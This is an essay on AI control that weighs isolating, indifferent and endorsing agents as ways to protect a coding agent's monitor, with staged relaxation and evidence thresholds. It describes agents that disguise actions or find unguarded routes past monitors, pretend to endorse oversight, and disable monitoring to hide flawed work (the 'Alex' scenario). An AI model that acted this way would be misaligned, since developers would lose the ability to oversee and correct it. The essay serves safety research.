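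OpenAI concludes from the fall in Astra's monitorability that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading chains of thought. It is investigating monitors that read activations.

None of these claims is evidence of endorsement. To fit a probe for endorsement, researchers would need activations from agents that they knew supported their monitors and from others that they knew only pretended to. They can train a model to pretend, but they have no independent way to confirm that another model's support is genuine. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also questions such assessments because the models doing the evaluating come largely from the same family as the model under test and may share its assumptions. It concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are too confident, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

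Developers might avoid this problem by fitting a probe to an early version of the model, before it can deceive its monitors, and following the same internal direction through later training. The monitors' evidence about the agent is more trustworthy at that early stage. Heidari and colleagues found that the direction they used for test awareness hardly changed between Olmo's later training stages, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). But the similarity between the base model and those later versions was only 0.72 to 0.83. A direction can also stay the same while the agent's behaviour comes to depend on something else, so developers would still need to check that changing the direction changes what the agent does.

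### How each protection fails

The three protections differ in how easily a developer would discover a mistake.

| Protection | What it assumes | How it fails | Whether the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can't reach the monitor or control everything it reads | The agent finds an unguarded route or disguises its actions | Often, if an outside record covers the route, but a good disguise may leave no sign |
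| Indifference | The agent gains nothing by interfering, and training really produced that goal | A gap in the goal gives it a reason to interfere, or it breaks the monitor by accident | An accident usually would, but an agent with a reason to interfere may hide it |
| Endorsement | The agent wants a working monitor and understands what the monitor is for | Its support is pretended, or it supports a mistaken idea of the monitor | An honest mistake probably would, but pretence may not until the agent acts |

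Endorsement does the most good if it is real, but its worst failure, an agent that only pretends to endorse its monitor, is the hardest to detect. A developer fooled by the pretence may remove the barriers that would have limited the damage. Isolating an agent that would have protected its monitor anyway is a less harmful mistake, because the developer loses only some speed and money. This is the main argument for starting with isolation even if endorsement is the eventual aim.

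### Relaxing isolation in stages

The billing company could first let the agent work only on a copy of the software, with its monitor on another machine and a person approving every change. After enough clean runs, the agent could install small repairs that the company can easily reverse. Later it might work on the live system, and it would have a say over its monitor only at the end. At each stage, isolation would limit the damage from a wrong judgement and protect the records that the next judgement depends on.

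OpenAI did something similar internally. After an Astra model passes its alignment tests, it goes through a period of restricted deployment before more staff can use it as a coding agent. Monitors cover all its tool use and can alert people to stop it.

A company can relax isolation without removing it. Yudkowsky would keep the barriers even around an agent that seemed to need none, and some of them take little effort to maintain. The billing company could stop reviewing every repair and still keep the monitor on a separate machine. This would save most of the reviewers' time without relying on the agent's good will to keep the monitor intact.

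### When the evidence may never be enough

The company needs more evidence as the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose it will accept an expected loss of $10 per run. At the first stage, the agent can do at most $1,000 of damage, so the company needs to know that serious misconduct occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. As in the tests of rewritten agents, about 300 clean runs give 95% confidence of that. At the last stage, the agent could do up to $10 million of damage, and the company would need about three million clean runs to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

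Even three million runs would establish this only if the agent behaves the same way when more is at stake. An agent that is waiting to gain control over its monitor has a strong reason to do flawless work until then, so the early stages would test its competence and care but not its intentions.

Developers can also spoil the evidence of endorsement by punishing the misbehaviour they catch. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* imagines an agent called Alex that sometimes disables monitoring to hide flaws in its work. Its developers punish what they catch but keep using Alex because they want its labour. Each round makes Alex more careful or more patient, until the developers observe no misbehaviour. Their records would then look just like those of a company whose agent had come to endorse its monitor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to take this scenario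 seriously, arguing that agents that pursue reward are probably noticeable at first, while agents that pursue influence are harder to spot, so training away the noticeable ones may leave the others behind.

A supporter of staged reliance can answer that the company doesn't have to punish what it finds. It could repair the faulty tasks and hold some tests out of training, as described earlier, and return to tighter isolation after any failure. A clean record would then be stronger evidence of endorsement, though the agent might still be waiting until it can defeat the monitor. Byrnes thinks success is possible but calls the prospect "a terrifying awful mess".

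If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the company can stop at an earlier stage and keep requiring human approval for the agent's larger changes. That is tolerable for billing software but harder to accept for a developer whose agents are building the next model. People would have to review that work quickly enough to keep up with competitors, and the agents might eventually understand the barriers better than the reviewers do.
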